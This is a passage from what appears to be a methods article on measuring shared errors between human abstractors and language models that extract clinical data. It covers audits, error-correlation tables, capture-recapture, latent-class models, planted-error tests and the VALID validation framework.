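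Auditors also make mistakes. With an error rate of 2%, an auditor would wrongly dispute about six correct values in 300, nearly as many as the real errors in the example above. Someone therefore has to recheck each mismatch against the source before counting it. This is discrepant resolution on a smaller scale, and an error that all three people make will still go undetected. An audit therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, which is closer to the true number when the auditor knows more than the readers did.

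A small pilot can help measure shared errors. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* describes an audit of health records that began with a pilot wave of chart reviews. The researchers used the pilot to revise their protocol and make sure the auditors agreed with one another before starting the next wave.

### The table a study should publish

Once researchers have resolved the disagreements and audited a sample of the agreed fields, they can fill in a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented numbers for 2,000 fields.

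| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 1,820 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The reviewer and the model enter the same wrong value in 30 of the 40 shared errors and different wrong values in 10. The adjudicator finds those 10 among the disagreements. The other 30 have to be estimated by auditing fields where the two agree. If the auditor checks 370 of the 1,850 agreed fields, or one in five, and finds 6 errors, the estimate is five times 6, or 30.

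The person gets 100 fields wrong and the model 120. If their errors were independent, they would share 6. The earlier formula for correlated errors, written in counts, gives

*r* = (1,820 × 40 − 80 × 60) / √(1,900 × 100 × 1,880 × 120) = 0.33

The numerator is the product of the cell where both readers are right and the cell where both are wrong, minus the product of the other two cells. The denominator uses the row and column totals.

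Without the audit, the 30 matching errors would count as correct, and the results would look much better.

| | With the audit | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error rate | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Model's error rate | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of the model's errors that the person gets right | 67% | 89% |
| Error correlation | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are the ones that matter for double data entry, and leaving out 30 of 2,000 fields badly distorts both. It always makes the readers look more independent than they are.

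Publishing a separate table for each important field would help, because a total made up mostly of birth dates could easily hide a shared misunderstanding of tumour size. Teams that already pay for double abstraction have most of the data needed. In their heart registry study, Matheson and colleagues used the roughly 4,600 answers on which the two abstractors agreed as the reference standard, except for a few that a quality review flagged. If 1% of those agreed answers were wrong, the standard would contain about 46 errors.

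### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and then see what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many errors a dataset contains when two people check it separately.

Suppose one checker finds 40 errors and another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same errors. The second checker has found 24 of the first checker's 40, or 60%. If they found 60% of all the errors too, their 30 must come from a total of 50:

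40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about 4 of the estimated 50 remain undetected. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the checkers had 20 errors in common instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60, with 10 undetected.

The method assumes that a checker is no more likely to find an error the other checker found than one the other missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to spot, so the two checkers overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, the 50 errors in the example are all slips, and the database contains another 50 from a coding rule that both checkers get wrong. The checkers would report the same numbers, so the estimate would still be 4 errors left, when the true number is 54.

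A positive correlation between checkers therefore makes the capture-recapture estimate a minimum. An estimate of 200 remaining errors still shows that the project needs more checking, but an estimate of 4 offers little reassurance because the true number may be higher. Checkers who work differently should give a better estimate, so a person and a model may be a better pair than two people who trained together. This holds only if someone confirms each reported error in the source. However, two checkers who review the same model's draft will tend to miss the same errors.

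### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

*Latent-class models* also need no reference standard. They treat the true value of each field as hidden, or *latent*, and estimate the true values and error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version for several readers in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for two medical tests in 1980.

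It may seem impossible to learn how accurate readers are from their answers alone. The simplest case shows how it works. Take a yes-or-no field where each reader is equally likely to get a true yes and a true no wrong. Two independent readers with error rates *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *ab* of the fields. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

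*g*<sub>AB</sub> = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

A third reader, C, adds two more equations, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. The solution for reader A is

(1 − 2*a*)² = *g*<sub>AB</sub> × *g*<sub>AC</sub> / *g*<sub>BC</sub>

If A agrees with B on 86% of fields and with C on 77%, while B and C agree on 74%, the error rates can be calculated as 5% for A, 10% for B and 20% for C without anyone looking at a chart.

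Dawid and Skene's model is more general. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it gives each reader a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely the reader is to give each answer for each true value. One reader might often miss a diagnosis but rarely invent one. A computer can start by assuming that the majority is right and estimate each reader's matrix from that. It can then use the matrices to give better readers more weight, and repeat the process until the estimates barely change.

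Two readers alone don't provide enough information to estimate how accurate each one is. Hui and Walter solved this by using two groups of patients, with the condition more common in one group than in the other. For example, a project could compare a person and a model at a general hospital and a cancer centre. This gives just enough numbers to estimate both readers' accuracy, provided that each reader is equally accurate in both places.

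All of these calculations assume that the readers' errors are independent once the true value is fixed. Without this assumption, readers who agree much more than chance need not both be good, because they may be making the same mistakes.

The next example applies the three-reader formula to a person and two models, each of which gets 10% of the fields wrong. In the second column, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.46, the figure for the two models that read the prostate cancer trials. The person's errors are independent of both models' errors.

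| | All errors independent | Models share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees with each model | 82% | 82% |
| Models agree with each other | 82% | 90% |
| Estimated error rate of the person | 10% | 14% |
| Estimated error rate of each model | 10% | 5% |

The formula treats the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy. It therefore estimates their error rate at half the true rate and attributes the disagreements to errors by the person. A team that trusted these estimates might drop the person, its only independent reader.

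Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study the same failure when language models judge other models' output. They construct a case with three judges in which the standard method chooses the wrong label with near certainty, even though it uses the correct error rates for every judge. They also prove that in some cases the standard method keeps making a constant share of errors however many judges vote, while a method that accounts for dependence between judges becomes almost perfect. Their own method, which accounts for this dependence, performed better than the standard ones on three real datasets.

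But with only a few readers, it is hard to estimate the dependence as well. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains that adding dependence to the model can leave too many unknowns for the data to determine a unique answer. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data well and still give different accuracies. The FDA shares this concern and recommends reporting the results of several models.

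*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in a simulation that wrongly assuming independence in a latent-class model biased the estimates, but much less than treating an imperfect test as the truth did. A project that currently treats its abstractors' answers as correct might therefore get better estimates by using three readers and a latent-class model. It shouldn't use the same model to decide whether the readers are independent, since the model may already assume that they are.

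### Planting errors

When a person verifies a model's draft, a project can test the reviewer by changing some correct values in the draft beforehand. The trial of physicians who received altered ChatGPT recommendations used a similar method. Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, and also corrects 84 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the draft contained 84 / 0.7 = 120 real errors, and 36 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

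Planted errors have to be as hard to notice as the real ones. Suppose a reviewer corrects 63 real errors and catches 90% of planted typing mistakes. The estimate would be 70 real errors, with 7 left uncorrected. But a model rarely mistypes. If its real errors are mostly omissions, and the reviewer catches only 45% of the real errors, there were 140 and 77 remain. Good planted errors would include leaving out a value that appears only once, in an old note, or recording a tumour size of 037 from the right report but using the wrong rule. The best source of planted errors is probably the model's own mistakes in a pilot.

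The project should also plant only a few errors, because a reviewer who keeps finding errors will become more alert than usual. It needs a reliable list of the values it changed so that it can restore them all afterwards.

The 2026 protocol includes a test like this for the model. The researchers will give Claude some of its own extractions, both correct answers and known errors, and ask it to check them against the article. If it doesn't find the errors, they will tell it which items to correct. But the known errors will come from items on which the two teams disagreed, so the test will leave out mistakes that the model and the human team both made, for which a project would most need another check.

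Planted errors in a draft can't test a blind second reader, who never sees the draft. To test one, researchers could write artificial records with known answers and include traps, such as a copied note that contradicts the medication list. Giving the same records to a person and a model would fill in the two-by-two table directly. The results would cover only the traps the researchers thought of, so they would still need to audit real charts.

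### What current validation frameworks ask for

The most developed framework for clinical data that models have extracted comes from Flatiron Health, a US company that sells cancer data from patients' records. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, call it VALID and set out three kinds of check:

- **Accuracy of each variable**, using expert human abstraction as the benchmark.
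- **Automatic checks** for contradictory or implausible data.
- **Replication**, which means running the same analysis on the model's data and on human-abstracted data or an outside standard.

The framework also calls for separate results by demographic group. *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) gives a practical reason to look beyond accuracy scores: a date that is wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order.

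In 2026, *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World*, by Ward, Qian and colleagues, applied VALID to a dataset of 373,524 patients with prostate cancer. Two abstractors read each patient's records in test sets of 349 to 500 people. The model's F1 score was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and for the spread of the cancer, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. For one group of treated patients, median survival was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the abstracted data.

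Few projects test their data this thoroughly, but all three checks can miss an error that the model shares with the abstractors. The first counts a shared error as correct, and the second catches it only if the value looks implausible. The third, replication, can miss it because both datasets contain the same mistake. For example, if the model and the abstractors both record the spread of a cancer three months late, survival measured from that date will be three months too short in both datasets, and the results will match. An outside standard could reveal this, but only if the error is large enough to stand out from ordinary differences between groups of patients.

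*Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* (Estevez, Benedum and colleagues, 2022), Flatiron's earlier framework, acknowledges part of this problem when it compares models with human abstraction "to the extent that human labeling is seen as a gold-standard". It sets no threshold for acceptable accuracy, because that depends on how researchers will use the data. It mentions another group's suggestion of more than 85% recall and 90% precision, but notes that the suggestion has no empirical basis.

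Flatiron has a commercial interest in the answer because its staff use VALID to evaluate data that the company sells. Cohen, who works there, offers buyers a checklist for asking what reference dataset the supplier used and why anyone should trust it. A buyer could also ask, more specifically, whether someone who had seen neither answer checked a random sample of the fields on which the model and the abstractors agreed. Auditing 300 of those fields would add little cost for a company that already has two people abstract hundreds of records.
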